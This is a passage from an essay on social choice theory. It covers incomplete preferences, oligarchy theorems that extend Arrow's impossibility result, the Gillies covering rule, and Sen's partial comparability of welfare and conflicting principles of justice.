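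Nadia's choices will look strange to an observer who does not know where she started. If she has the seaside holiday without the £50, she keeps it when offered the mountains. If she has the mountains, she keeps them when offered the seaside holiday with £50. And she would exchange the seaside holiday without the £50 for the one with it. An observer who treats each choice as a preference will find a cycle, although her preferences contain none and nobody can exploit her. Mandler (2005) argues in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* that intransitive choices can be rational when preferences are incomplete.

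These replies show only that a person with incomplete preferences can avoid the loss. Someone with a poor memory and no plan may still incur it, and so may have a practical reason to settle on an ordering, even an arbitrary one.

### From a person to a legislature

A legislature can suffer the same loss with no travel agent involved. Suppose a town council has approved the improved clinic. This year a councillor proposes the library instead, and the council, which has not ranked the two, agrees. Next year another councillor proposes the original clinic, nobody puts the improved clinic back on the agenda, and the council agrees again. The town now has a clinic that everyone considers worse than the one the council had approved.

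However, a change of members can produce the same sequence even if every council has a complete ranking.

| Council | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| This year's | library, improved clinic, original clinic |
| Next year's | improved clinic, original clinic, library |

This year's council replaces the improved clinic with the library, which it considers better. Next year's council, offered only the original clinic as a replacement, prefers it to the library and switches. Both councils have orderings and consider the improved clinic better than the original, but the town still ends up with the original. Completeness protects a chooser from this result if its ranking stays the same, but a legislature's ranking often changes.

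It is also less clear who made a mistake. Nadia made both trades herself and bears the loss. Next year's councillors never turned down the improved clinic, and they may reasonably say that they aren't responsible for their predecessors' decision. The residents bear the loss, and they have good reason to want procedures that prevent it, whoever is on the council.

Some of Nadia's remedies suit a legislature better than a person. A council keeps minutes, so it can easily find out what it has turned down. It could let any member put a rejected option back on the agenda if it is still available. With the improved clinic back on the menu, the original clinic is no longer maximal. Planning is harder because one council usually cannot bind the next, though a contract or multi-year budget may partly do so.

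### The cost of favouring existing policy

Many legislatures favour the status quo, for example by treating a tied vote as a defeat for the motion. For a society with an incomplete ranking, the corresponding rule is to change a policy only when the alternative is strictly better. This rule prevents the loss in the clinic example, provided the ranking itself does not change. It also allows the town to abandon an option that everyone considers inferior. If the existing plan is to let the museum have the money, the council can replace it with the library or the clinic, since both are better.

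The rule restricts society's choice much more when the ranking contains few strict preferences. Suppose again that ten people rank twenty policies at random, and that society uses the unanimity rule. The chance that all ten prefer a given alternative to the existing policy is 1 in 1,024. With nineteen alternatives, the chance that at least one can replace the existing policy is less than 2 per cent. The maximal rule by itself would usually let society choose almost any of the twenty.

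In the 1963 edition, Arrow worried about "democratic paralysis", in which a society fails to act because its members cannot agree on what to do, not because they want to do nothing. The status quo rule requires such inaction. It also makes the outcome depend on history, since two towns with the same residents and options may keep different policies only because they started with different ones.

Under the status quo rule, the choice between unranked options depends on which one is already in place. That may not matter much if one town has a library and the other a clinic, but it matters a great deal if the existing policy is unjust. In a slave society that used the unanimity rule and counted slaveholders' preferences, slavery and abolition would be unranked, because the slaveholders would prefer slavery and the enslaved people abolition. The maximal rule would permit abolition, but the status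 quo rule would forbid it until every slaveholder agreed.

The problem is partly due to the unanimity rule, which lets a slaveholder block any judgement that abolition is better. A society with a less demanding standard for strict preference would have fewer gaps in its ranking, so the status quo would win by default less often. But as long as some gaps remain, favouring existing policy benefits those who already do well under it.

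A rule based on past choices is less conservative. A council that follows this rule may replace the improved clinic with the library and later change back, but it may not move from the library to the original clinic. It can act when its members disagree, without moving to a policy worse than one it gave up. It could still waste money by switching back and forth. But if the council counts the cost of each change as part of the outcome, the improved clinic after two expensive changes is worse than the improved clinic it gave up, so the rule forbids the return.

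## What becomes of Arrow's theorem without completeness

The unanimity rule avoids a dictator by giving up completeness, but it gives every person a veto and may rank very few pairs when the group is large. Giving up completeness does not make room for better rules, with fewer gaps and no vetoes, as long as the social preference relation must be transitive and the rule must satisfy IIA.

### Oligarchy instead of dictatorship

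A group of people is decisive if society strictly prefers x to y whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else prefers. A dictator is a decisive group of one, and weak Pareto makes the whole society a decisive group. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, proved a theorem about such groups for at least three alternatives and a finite number of people. Suppose a collective choice rule satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and IIA, and the social preference relation is always a quasi-ordering. Then there is exactly one group G such that

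- G is decisive, and
- if any member of G strictly prefers x to y, then y is not socially at least as good as x.

A group like this is an oligarchy. If two of its members have opposite strict preferences over x and y, neither option is socially at least as good as the other, so xNy. Each member is therefore a vetoer, who can prevent an option they strictly prefer from tying with the other as well as from losing to it.

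The proof first shows that a group G with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose society prefers x to y whenever all members of G prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Take any third option z and consider this profile.

| People | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Members of G | x, y, z |
| Everyone else | y first, then x and z in any order |

Society prefers x to y by assumption and y to z by weak Pareto, so by transitivity it prefers x to z. Nothing in the profile restricts how people outside G rank x against z, so by IIA the members of G can always get x ranked above z. If the members of G instead rank z above x and x above y, and everyone else ranks x last, the same reasoning shows that G can always get z ranked above y. Repeating these two steps extends the result to every pair, so G is decisive.

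Let G be a decisive group with no smaller decisive group inside it. Such a group exists because the whole society is decisive and finite. Suppose some members of G strictly prefer x to y, but yRx holds socially. These members cannot be all of G, since society would then prefer x to y. Take a third option w, and place it as follows without changing anyone's preference between x and y.

| People | Ranking, best to worst |
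|---|---|
| Members of G who prefer x to y | x, w, y |
| Other members of G | x and y as before, then w |
| People outside G | w, then x and y as before |

By IIA, yRx still holds. Every member of G prefers x to w, so xPw, and transitivity gives yPw. But only the other members of G prefer y to w, and everyone else prefers w to y. Since a group with power over one pair has power over every pair, those other members form a decisive group smaller than G. This is a contradiction, so yRx is false.

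There cannot be two oligarchies, because one would have a member who did not belong to the other. If this member preferred y to x and everyone in the other oligarchy preferred x to y, society would have to prefer x to y, but the member's veto would rule that out.

The theorem leaves the size of the oligarchy open. If the rule treats people equally, so that swapping their rankings never changes the result, the oligarchy must include everyone. Weymark also considers a stronger Pareto principle: if everyone considers x at least as good as y, then xRy, and if in addition someone strictly prefers x, then xPy. Together with equal treatment, this leaves only the unanimity rule, which he calls the strong Pareto rule, under which xRy holds exactly when everyone considers x at least as good as y. Anyone who strictly prefers y to x can prevent xRy, and if no one does, the stronger Pareto principle guarantees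 xRy.

A smaller oligarchy would rank more pairs. If its members rank the options at random and without ties, two members agree on about half of all pairs, and all three members of a larger oligarchy agree on about a quarter. Weymark describes this as a trade-off between sharing power widely and having a nearly complete social preference. In his result, the pairs left unranked depend on what people prefer, whereas Fishburn fixed in advance which pairs society must rank.

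### Ties instead of gaps

The philosopher Allan Gibbard had already found an oligarchy by keeping completeness and weakening transitivity to quasi-transitivity. He shows that Arrow's other conditions then give power to an oligarchy, and that society is indifferent between two options when the oligarchs disagree about them. Gibbard wrote the paper, *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014), in 1969–70 in reply to Frederic Schick's proposal that social indifference need not be transitive, but it was not published for more than forty years.

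The proof of Weymark's theorem needs only a small change when strict preference is transitive but R may not be. In that case yRx and xPw no longer imply yPw, but yPx and xPw still do, so the argument shows that yPx is false whenever a member of the oligarchy strictly prefers x to y. If R is complete, it follows that xRy, so when two members have opposite strict preferences, both xRy and yRx hold and the options are tied.

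| Required of the social preference relation | Size of the oligarchy | Result when members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive and transitive | one or more | noncomparability |
| Complete and quasi-transitive | one or more | indifference |
| Complete and transitive | one | no disagreement is possible |

The last row is Arrow's theorem, which follows from the other two rows. An ordering meets the requirements of both, so if an oligarchy had two members, a disagreement between them would leave the options both tied and unranked. That is impossible, so the oligarchy has a single member, who is a dictator.

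Gibbard calls his group a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the rule that let any member of the old Polish parliament block its business. He considers it a poor system at any size. A small oligarchy can impose its will on everyone else, and if everyone is an oligarch, "social decision is paralyzed by the slightest controversy" (quoted in Duddy and Piggins, 2016, *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*). "Paralyzed" is too strong if a society may choose any maximal element, since it will still have something to choose. But the complaint is fair if we expect the social preference relation to narrow the choice.

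Sen's Pareto extension rule is the only one that satisfies Gibbard's conditions together with equal treatment and the stronger Pareto principle. Under this rule, xRy holds if someone strictly prefers x to y, or if everyone considers x at least as good as y. The resulting relation is R′, formed by treating every pair the unanimity rule leaves unranked as a tie.

The two rules can be compared on the three voters who rank Adams, Baker, Clark and Davis. The first voter ranks them in that order, the second ranks them Baker, Clark, Davis, Adams, and the third Clark, Davis, Adams, Baker.

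| Pair | First voter prefers | Second voter prefers | Third voter prefers | Unanimity rule | Pareto extension rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, Baker | Adams | Baker | Adams | unranked | tied |
| Adams, Clark | Adams | Clark | Clark | unranked | tied |
| Adams, Davis | Adams | Davis | Davis | unranked | tied |
| Baker, Clark | Baker | Baker | Clark | unranked | tied |
| Baker, Davis | Baker | Baker | Davis | unranked | tied |
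| Clark, Davis | Clark | Clark | Clark | Clark above Davis | Clark above Davis |

Under the unanimity rule, Adams, Baker and Clark are maximal and nobody is greatest. Under the Pareto extension rule, the same three are both maximal and greatest, but indifference is not transitive. Clark ties with Adams, and Adams ties with Davis, yet Clark is strictly better than Davis.

Weymark observes that when no individual is indifferent between any two options, the two kinds of oligarchy have the same maximal elements if they have the same members. A society that chooses maximal elements therefore gains nothing from completeness in this case, and it loses the transitivity of R. Duddy and Piggins prefer Weymark's approach because they find transitivity more compelling than completeness.

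But they are dissatisfied with both rules, because a single dissenter can turn a strict social preference into a gap or a tie. They suggest that social preference could instead come in degrees between 0 and 1, based on the proportion of people who prefer x to y. One dissenter among 300 people would then lower the degree from 1 to about 0.997. They prove that an oligarchy still exists, but on some definitions of quasi-transitivity for degrees, its members may only be able to keep the degree below 1, which is much less than a full veto. A society would still have to decide what degree is high enough to rule an option out. Each preference in Condorcet's cycle has a degree of two-thirds, so any threshold at or below that would bring the cycle back.

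Oligarchies also arise when people combine information other than preferences. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, study rules for merging different people's networks of links, such as their views about which arguments in a debate attack which others. They identify conditions under which the only possible rules are oligarchies, which keep a link only if all the oligarchs accept it. Under slightly stronger conditions, only dictatorships remain.

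### Arrow's theorem without completeness or transitivity

Dropping completeness from Arrow's theorem weakens its conclusion from a dictator to an oligarchy, but an incomplete rule may still have to be dictatorial. Holliday and Kelley prove (Theorem 2.3) that Arrow's result needs neither completeness nor transitivity of R. With at least three alternatives, any rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and IIA has a dictator if its strict social preference P is always negatively transitive.

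The proof converts the rule into one that Arrow's theorem covers.

- For each profile, replace the social relation R with R′, which counts every gap as a tie, so that xR′y holds unless yPx does. Because P is negatively transitive, R′ is an ordering.
- R and R′ have the same strict preferences, so the new rule satisfies weak Pareto.
- The original rule satisfies IIA, so whether yPx holds depends only on how people rank x and y. The same is therefore true of xR′y, and the new rule satisfies IIA too.
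- By Arrow's theorem, the new rule has a dictator. Because the strict preferences are the same, this person is also a dictator under the original rule.

A rule could copy one person's strict preferences and leave options unranked wherever that person is indifferent. The social relation would often be incomplete, but its strict part, P, would be negatively transitive and the person would be a dictator.

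By contrast, the unanimity rule violates negative transitivity. With the four politicians, Clark is not better than Adams, and Adams is not better than Davis, but Clark is better than Davis. Majority rule violates it too, even though it is complete. In Condorcet's example, A does not beat C, and C does not beat B, but A beats B. Any rule that satisfies Arrow's other conditions without a dictator must sometimes violate negative transitivity, whether or not its rankings are complete. Giving up completeness helps only because an incomplete transitive relation can violate negative transitivity, while an ordering cannot.

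A society could weaken the requirement further and ask only that its strict preferences be acyclic. Acyclicity guarantees a maximal element on every finite menu, but it does not remove the vetoes. Holliday and Kelley cite a 1977 theorem by Julian Blau and Rajat Deb that assumes IIA, acyclicity, neutrality (the rule treats all options alike) and monotonicity (extra support for x over y never harms x in that comparison). Under these assumptions, if there are m options, then however we divide the voters into at most m groups, at least one group can veto any strict social preference that all its members oppose.

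Condorcet's method of building a cycle shows why. Divide 300 voters into four groups of 75 and give the groups these rankings.

| Group | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| First | A, B, C, D |
| Second | B, C, D, A |
| Third | C, D, A, B |
| Fourth | D, A, B, C |

Only the second group opposes ranking A above B, only the third opposes B above C, only the fourth opposes C above D, and only the first opposes D above A. If society could overrule each group, by neutrality and monotonicity it would do so here, and its preferences would form a cycle. At least one group must therefore have a veto. If the rule also treats voters alike, any 75 voters have a veto, so no option can rank above another unless more than three-quarters of the 300 voters prefer it. With twenty options, any 15 voters would have a veto. With at least as many options as voters, each voter can form a separate group, so at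 least one individual has a veto.

### How little comparability brings back the dictator

Cato (2018), in *Incomplete decision-making and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, uses a weak condition called minimal comparability: for every profile, there is at least one pair of distinct options x and y with xRy. A single strict preference or a single tie is enough, so the social ranking can be almost empty, whereas a critic of completeness may want one with only a few gaps.

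Even if we weaken completeness to minimal comparability, every rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and IIA, and whose social relation is always transitive, is dictatorial. By Weymark's theorem, such a rule has an oligarchy. If the oligarchy had at least two members, we could give one of them a ranking without ties and give the others the same ranking in reverse. They would disagree about every pair, so every pair would be unranked, which minimal comparability forbids. So the oligarchy has only one member, who is a dictator.

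So under these conditions, no rule without a dictator can guarantee even one comparison. How bad this is depends on the number of people. If a society has two people with opposite rankings, it seems reasonable to leave everything unranked. But under the unanimity rule, two such people can also prevent a society of a million from ranking anything, even if the other 999,998 agree completely. The vetoes seem to be at fault there, since an incomplete ranking need not give two people so much weight.

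Cato (2020), in *Incompleteness, regularity, and collective preference*, shows that if the social relation is transitive and regular, then unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and IIA again imply a dictator. Regularity, the condition that allowed Eliaz and Ok to distinguish gaps from ties, requires that when two options are unranked, some third option is better or worse than one of them. When two oligarchs have opposite rankings, society has no strict preferences, so there is no such third option. A society without a dictator that meets Arrow's other conditions will therefore sometimes have gaps that nobody could distinguish from ties by observing its choices.

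Another way to limit incompleteness is to allow gaps only where they do not affect the final choice. In *Aggregating partially ordered preferences*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues consider social quasi-orderings in which either all the top options are tied with one another or all the bottom options are. A top option is one that no other option is strictly better than, and a bottom option is one that is not strictly better than any other. Everything else may be unranked, and individuals may have incomplete preferences too. They prove that, with at least two people and three options, any rule that produces such quasi-orderings and satisfies weak Pareto and IIA has at least one "weak dictator", a person such that whenever they strictly prefer x to y, society either strictly prefers x to y or leaves them unranked. The result also holds when individual preferences are complete.

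The term "weak dictator" is a little misleading, because under the unanimity rule everyone is one. But when individual preferences are complete, Cato's theorem gives the stronger conclusion that the rule must have a dictator in Arrow's sense. This follows because the restriction on top and bottom options implies minimal comparability. If no two options were comparable, every option would be both a top and a bottom option, and none would be tied.

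This matters for Arrow's argument about the need to choose, because the top options in a finite quasi-ordering are all tied exactly when the full menu has a greatest element, meaning an option at least as good as all the others. So even if we require only that the full menu always have a greatest element, and not that society rank every pair, transitivity and Arrow's remaining conditions still imply a dictator. A critic who rejects the assumption that every pair is a possible menu, but still insists on greatest elements, does not escape Arrow's theorem.

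All of these results assume some version of the Pareto principle. Holliday and Kelley (2020), in *A note on Murakami's theorems and incomplete social choice*, replace it with the weaker requirement that, for any two distinct options x and y, society strictly prefers x to y in some profile. They show that if a transitive rule satisfies this requirement, unrestricted domain and IIA, then whenever everyone strictly prefers x to y, it always ranks x above y, always ranks y above x, or always leaves the two unranked.

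The last possibility is very strange, and it arises only because the social relation may be incomplete. In one example, society follows Lee's strict preference between two options when Kim is indifferent between them, and otherwise leaves them unranked. If everyone strictly prefers x to y, Kim is not indifferent, so society leaves x and y unranked. Yet Lee can put any option above any other when Kim is indifferent between them.

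Holliday and Kelley prove that, even without the Pareto principle, adding either minimal comparability or regularity means there must be a dictator or an "inverse dictator", someone whose strict preferences society always reverses. A rule that leaves options unranked when everyone agrees satisfies neither condition, since it would rank nothing if everyone had the same ranking without ties. A rule that follows unanimous preferences has a dictator by the argument about opposite rankings. If a rule reverses unanimous preferences, reversing its results gives a rule that follows them, so the original rule has an inverse dictator.

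### Letting other options count

Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, attributes the impossibility mainly to independence combined with what he calls fixity. Independence means that people's preferences about unavailable options do not affect the social choice, and fixity means that a single social preference relation determines the choice from every menu. If he is right, we should look for a better rule by reconsidering independence, not only by changing what we require of the social preference relation.

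Holliday and Kelley argue against IIA by comparing two elections.

| Voter | First election | Second election |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Second | B, A, C | B, C, A |
| Third | A, B, C | C, A, B |

Each voter ranks A and B the same way in both elections, and two of the three prefer A. In the first election, everyone puts C last, and it seems reasonable for society to rank A above B. The second election is Condorcet's example. Because it is symmetric, an acyclic rule that treats voters and candidates equally cannot rank any candidate above another. By IIA, such a rule cannot rank A above B in the first election either. So IIA prevents a two-to-one majority from deciding anything, even when there is no cycle to avoid.

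They propose to keep part of IIA. In their advantage-standard model, society strictly prefers x to y when the advantage of x over y exceeds a standard:

xPy if and only if Advantage(x,y) > Standard(x,y).

The advantage depends only on how people rank x and y, as IIA requires, but the standard may depend on the rest of the profile. If we measure advantages in whole numbers, the advantage of y over x is the negative of the advantage of x over y, and the standard is never below zero. In both elections, A's advantage over B is one vote. The standard can be zero in the first election and higher in the second, just as the pass mark in an exam may depend on how the other students perform.

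In the model, changes in preferences about other options can remove a strict social preference but cannot reverse it, a property called weak IIA. If x's advantage over y is large enough for x to rank above y in one profile, that advantage is positive. In any other profile with the same preferences over x and y, y's advantage over x is therefore negative and cannot exceed the standard for ranking above x.

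A points system violates even weak IIA. Suppose a first place is worth four points, a second place three, and so on, and that Smith and Jones both rank four options in the order x, y, z, w. If Brown ranks them y, x, z, w, then x beats y by 11 points to 10. If Brown instead ranks them y, z, w, x, then y beats x by 10 points to 9, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

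Holliday and Kelley prove that a rule fits their model exactly when it satisfies weak IIA and a condition they call orderability. Orderability requires that we can order the possible patterns of votes on x and y by how strongly they favour x. If society strictly prefers x to y, it must then still do so after a move to a pattern more favourable to x, provided the rest of the profile stays the same.

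However, weakening IIA is not enough if we still require an ordering. Nick Baigent showed in 1987 that weak IIA and weak Pareto still give someone too much power, because whenever that person strictly prefers x to y, x must be socially at least as good as y. A later correction showed that the theorem needs at least four options. Holliday and Kelley extend the result to rules that may be incomplete but whose strict preference is negatively transitive, and find that someone must still have a veto. A society that wants no one to have a veto must therefore give up both IIA and negative transitivity.

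### The covering rule

Giving up both makes some much more practical rules possible. One of them uses an idea that the mathematician Donald Gillies introduced in 1959. Say that x beats y if more people strictly prefer x to y than the reverse. Then x covers y if

- x beats y, and
- every option that beats x also beats y.

Under the Gillies covering rule, xPy holds when x covers y. Two options are tied if they beat the same options and lose to the same options. xRy holds when x covers y or the two are tied. All other pairs are unranked.

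The voters who ranked Adams, Baker, Clark and Davis produce these majority results.

| Candidate | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | Baker | Clark, Davis |
| Baker | Clark, Davis | Adams |
| Clark | Adams, Davis | Baker |
| Davis | Adams | Baker, Clark |

Clark covers Davis because Clark beats Davis, and so does Baker, the only candidate who beats Clark. Baker beats Clark but does not cover him, since Adams beats Baker and loses to Clark. The other four majority winners do not cover the candidates they beat, for similar reasons. For example, Adams beats Baker, but Clark beats Adams and loses to Baker. So the covering rule ranks only Clark above Davis, and Adams, Baker and Clark are maximal.

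In this small election, the unanimity rule gives the same answer, but the two rules can differ. Suppose there are 100 voters with each of the three rankings, and then one voter in the first group moves Davis above Clark. Under the unanimity rule, Clark and Davis become unranked and all four candidates are maximal. The covering rule still ranks Clark above Davis, whom he now beats by 299 votes to 1. Up to 149 of the 300 voters could switch Clark and Davis without changing any majority result, so the covering rule would still eliminate Davis.

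More generally, nobody has a veto under the covering rule if there are at least three voters. If one person prefers y to x and everyone else ranks x first, then x beats y and nothing beats x, so x covers y. The rule also treats voters equally. It satisfies weak Pareto because if everyone strictly prefers x to y, then x beats y, and any option that beats x also beats y by at least as many votes.

Covering is transitive even when majority preferences are cyclic. Suppose x covers y and y covers z. Then x beats z, because x beats y and everything that beats y also beats z. Anything that beats x also beats y, and therefore beats z too. So x covers z. Tied options have the same wins and losses, so either can replace the other in this argument, and R is therefore transitive as well as P.

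The two elections among A, B and C show that the rule violates IIA. In the first, nothing beats A, so A covers B. In the second, C beats A but not B, so A and B are unranked. In the advantage-standard model, the rule's advantage of x over y is x's majority margin over y. The standard is zero if every other option that beats x also beats y. Otherwise it is the total number of voters, which no margin can exceed.

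Incompleteness matters to how the rule works, because when voters change their minds about other options, a strict social preference for x over y either survives or gives way to noncomparability. Holliday and Kelley prove that if such a preference can give way only to a tie, a transitive rule that satisfies weak Pareto again has a group of vetoers when there are at least four options. So a society that wants a transitive ranking without vetoers has a good reason to allow noncomparability, and Arrow's remark about the need to choose is no reply to that reason.

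The number of gaps depends on the votes. If majority voting produces no cycles or ties, the covering rule adopts the majority ranking, which has no gaps. But a cycle can leave most pairs unranked, as it did with the four politicians. A surprising defect of the rule is that adding a voter who ranks a maximal candidate first can stop that candidate from being maximal.

Two other rules keep more of the majority's preferences when there is a cycle. Ranked Pairs accepts majority preferences from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle, while Split Cycle discards the preference with the smallest margin in each cycle. Both are acyclic, have no vetoers and fit the advantage-standard model. In the election between Evans, Ford and Grant, both drop Grant's one-vote win over Evans and leave Evans as the only maximal candidate, whereas the covering rule leaves all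 three. But their strict preferences are not always transitive, so unlike the covering rule, they do not guarantee path independence.

Holliday and Kelley intend their argument to apply to voting, where it is persuasive. A majority for A over B may be enough to settle the matter in one election but part of an unresolvable cycle in another. The argument is less convincing if xPy means that x is better for society. Whether a clinic would do a town more good than a library should not depend on how the residents rank a museum that will not be built. Economists who study social welfare have usually kept IIA and added information about each pair by comparing how much different people would gain or lose.

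## Incompleteness from limited welfare comparisons and conflicting values

Suppose every resident of the town has a complete ranking of the options and can say how much better one is for them than another. To judge which option is better for the town, a planner must still weigh some residents' gains against other residents' losses. It may be clear that a large gain outweighs a slight loss, but unclear exactly how large a gain must be to outweigh a given loss. The social ranking will then be incomplete even though every resident's ranking is complete.

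### Weighing one person's gain against another's loss

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had concentrated on two extreme positions. Some, such as Alfred Marshall, assumed we can fully compare different people's welfare, while others, such as Robbins, assumed we cannot compare it at all. Many everyday judgements fit neither position. One of Sen's examples is the legend that Nero played music while Rome burned. Suppose the fire gave Nero 100 units of pleasure and took 10 units from each of 100,000 other Romans. Most of us would say that it reduced the Romans' total welfare. Someone who refuses all comparisons between people cannot say this, because one of Nero's units might count for more than 10,000 of anyone else's. We can reject that possibility without knowing the right ratio.

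Sen's method, partial comparability, allows a range of relative weights and ranks one option above another only if every weight in the range agrees. For two people, let w be the number of units of person 1's welfare that one unit of person 2's welfare counts for. If u₁ and u₂ measure the two people's welfare, then

xRy if and only if [u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + w[u₂(x) − u₂(y)] ≥ 0 for every w in the range.

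Suppose the planner thinks that w lies between 0.5 and 2, and is considering a change that would make person 1 lose 2 units. If person 2 gains 3 units, that gain counts for as little as 1.5 units or as much as 6, so the net effect ranges from −0.5 to +4. The change is worse than the status quo at some weights and better at others, so the two are unranked. If person 2 instead gains 5 units, the net effect ranges from +0.5 to +8. The change is then an improvement at every weight in the range, so the planner can rank it above the status quo without knowing which weight is right.

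| Person 2's gain | Overall change if w = 0.5 | Overall change if w = 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 0 | worse than the status quo |
| 3 | −0.5 | +4 | unranked |
| 4 | 0 | +6 | better than the status quo |
| 5 | +0.5 | +8 | better than the status quo |

We need to check only the two ends of the range, because the overall change rises steadily with w. With a loss of 2 units, the gap covers every gain between 1 and 4. These boundaries are less exact than they look, because a planner who is unsure of the ratio will probably also be unsure whether its lowest reasonable value is 0.5 or 0.45.

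The gap shrinks as the planner narrows the range. The next table keeps person 1's loss at 2 units.

| Range of w | Gains for person 2 that leave the change unranked |
|---|---|
| any positive number | every gain |
| 0.5 to 2 | between 1 and 4 |
| 0.8 to 1.25 | between 1.6 and 2.5 |
| exactly 1 | none |

If w can be any positive number, xRy holds only when neither person is worse off under x than under y. This is the unanimity rule, which ignores the sizes of the loss and the gain. At the other extreme, a single weight gives a complete utilitarian ordering, which ranks options by the weighted sum of people's welfare. Sen developed what he calls a continuum of intermediate assumptions between the two. For example, the change with a gain of 3 units is unranked when w ranges from 0.5 to 2, but it is an improvement once the planner can narrow the range to 0.8 to 1.25.

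For any range, the resulting relation is a quasi-ordering. If x's weighted total is at least as high as y's at every weight, and y's is at least as high as z's, then x's is at least as high as z's. Narrowing the range never reverses a ranking, since an inequality that holds at every weight in the original range also holds at the weights that remain. At most, an existing strict preference becomes a tie. For example, when person 2 gains exactly 4 units, the change is better than the status quo on the original range but only equally good if w turns out to be exactly 0.5.

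Unlike the unanimity rule, partial comparability need not give anyone a veto. Person 1 prefers the status quo in both of the original cases, yet society prefers the change when person 2 gains 5 units. This does not contradict Weymark's theorem about oligarchies, which applies to rules that use only people's rankings. Each person ranks the change and the status quo the same way whether person 2 gains 3 units or 5, so a rule that satisfies Arrow's IIA would have to treat the two cases alike. Partial comparability violates Arrow's IIA because it uses more information about the two options than people's rankings of them. Unlike the covering rule, it does not let third options affect the result.

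### Unknown weights and weights that do not exist

The range from 0.5 to 2 could mean that there is a true ratio but the planner does not know it. One option is then at least as good as the other, even if the planner cannot tell which. Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal comparisons of the good*, sees the difficulty this way, as a limit on what we can know rather than on what is possible. Alternatively, there may be no true ratio, because all the facts about two people's lives rule out ratios below 0.5 and above 2 but favour none in between. Even a planner who knew everything would then leave some pairs unranked.

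Sen's formula works equally well whether the exact weights are unknown or there is no fact about them, so it cannot show which interpretation is correct. Partial comparability alone therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that we often cannot justify any complete ranking. To conclude that no complete ranking exists, one must also argue that there is no fact about the exact weights.

The interpretation affects what a planner should do. Suppose a policy gives 10,000 residents 3 units each and takes 2 units from each of 10,000 others. Each resident's unit may count for anything between 0.5 and 2 on some common standard, independently of everyone else's. The total gain of 30,000 could then count for only 15,000, and the total loss of 20,000 for as much as 40,000, so the policy is unranked against the status quo. But if the range only reflects ignorance about each resident, and there is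 no reason to think that the winners' units count for less than the losers', the errors will largely cancel out, and the planner can be almost certain that the policy is an improvement. If the residents have no true weights, there are no errors to cancel, so the planner cannot reason this way.

Even when the weights are merely unknown, averaging over them may not give a clear answer. Suppose person 1 loses 2 units, person 2 gains 2, and w is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. In person 1's units, the gain is worth 1 or 4, which averages 2.5 and exceeds the loss. In person 2's units, the loss is worth 4 or 1, which also averages 2.5 and exceeds the gain. Whether the change looks good therefore depends on whose units the planner holds fixed. The planner needs a common scale before averaging, and the lack of such a scale was the original difficulty.

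The method also assumes that only the sum of welfare matters. Someone who thinks that the worst-off should have priority, or that people have rights that a larger total cannot override, may reject the planner's ranking even if the planner knows every weight exactly.

### Principles that agree only in part

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen describes three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla spent months making it. A utilitarian would probably give the flute to Anne, an egalitarian to Bob and a libertarian to Carla. Sen thinks that each theorist has a serious argument that does not depend on favouring a particular child, and that impartial people may therefore disagree about who should have the flute.

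There could also be a fourth child, Dan, who already has plenty of toys, cannot play the flute and did not help to make it. Three principles might then rank the possible owners as follows.

| Principle | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| The flute should give as much enjoyment as possible | Anne, Bob, Carla, Dan |
| The poorest should come first | Bob, then Anne and Carla tied, then Dan |
| People should keep what they make | Carla, then Anne, Bob and Dan tied |

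Let xRy mean that all three principles rank x at least as high as y. Dan is the worst choice, since no principle ranks him above any of the others and each of the others ranks above him on at least one principle. Anne, Bob and Carla remain unranked against one another. Someone choosing among the four children has good reason not to choose Dan, even without a complete theory of who deserves flutes.

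Conflicting values can make a social preference relation incomplete in the same way that partial comparability does, with principles in place of welfare weights. For example, people may weigh equity and liberty differently. If one reform greatly reduces poverty and restricts liberty only slightly, every reasonable weighting may favour it. If another does less for the poor and restricts liberty more, some reasonable weightings may favour it while others do not.

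Two options are unranked only if our reasons, examined as well as we can, do not put either above the other. The lack of a common unit for equity and liberty does not by itself prevent us from ranking them. Sen points out that somebody who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them, although no unit measures both.

In Sen's method, each person first works out a ranking they can defend after considering other people's reasons, and this ranking may be incomplete. Society can then act on the comparisons that people share, possibly after further public discussion has changed some minds. Two options may therefore remain unranked because individuals cannot rank them, or because they rank them differently.

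### Condemning injustice without an ideal

A shared partial ranking can be enough to condemn a clear injustice, as in Smith's and Wollstonecraft's arguments against slavery. Sen's other examples include famine, chronic undernourishment and preventable epidemics. In a 2018 article, Sen says that incompleteness can be an essential part of rational reflection and asks how theories of justice should make room for it.

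Sen requires agreement based on reasons that can survive impartial scrutiny. If he required everyone's preferences to agree, slaveholders could block the judgement that abolition is better. He quotes Shakespeare's *King John*, in which Philip the Bastard plans to call wealth a sin while he is a beggar and beggary a vice once he is rich. A slaveholder whose only argument is that slavery is profitable is just as self-interested, so that preference does not make the social ranking incomplete.

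However, much then depends on which principles pass the test. Slaveholders also appealed to property rights, which people can defend without mentioning their own interests. If an absolute right to existing property counted as a reasonable principle, slavery and abolition would again be unranked. Sen can reply that no defensible account of property allows one person to own another. That is surely right, but it is a moral argument that must be made before we look for agreement. Admitting more principles, like widening the range of weights, leaves fewer rankings, and a society that admits every principle somebody holds will have very few. Admitting only one principle gives a complete ranking, but one that many reasonable people reject.

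Critics of this approach may also object that partial agreement is least useful where people most need guidance. Few people now defend slavery or famine, but they disagree about how heavily to tax inheritance, how much to spend on the old rather than the young, and how much liberty to give up for public health. Reasonable principles often conflict on these matters, so a theory that ranks options only where those principles agree will leave the main proposals unranked.

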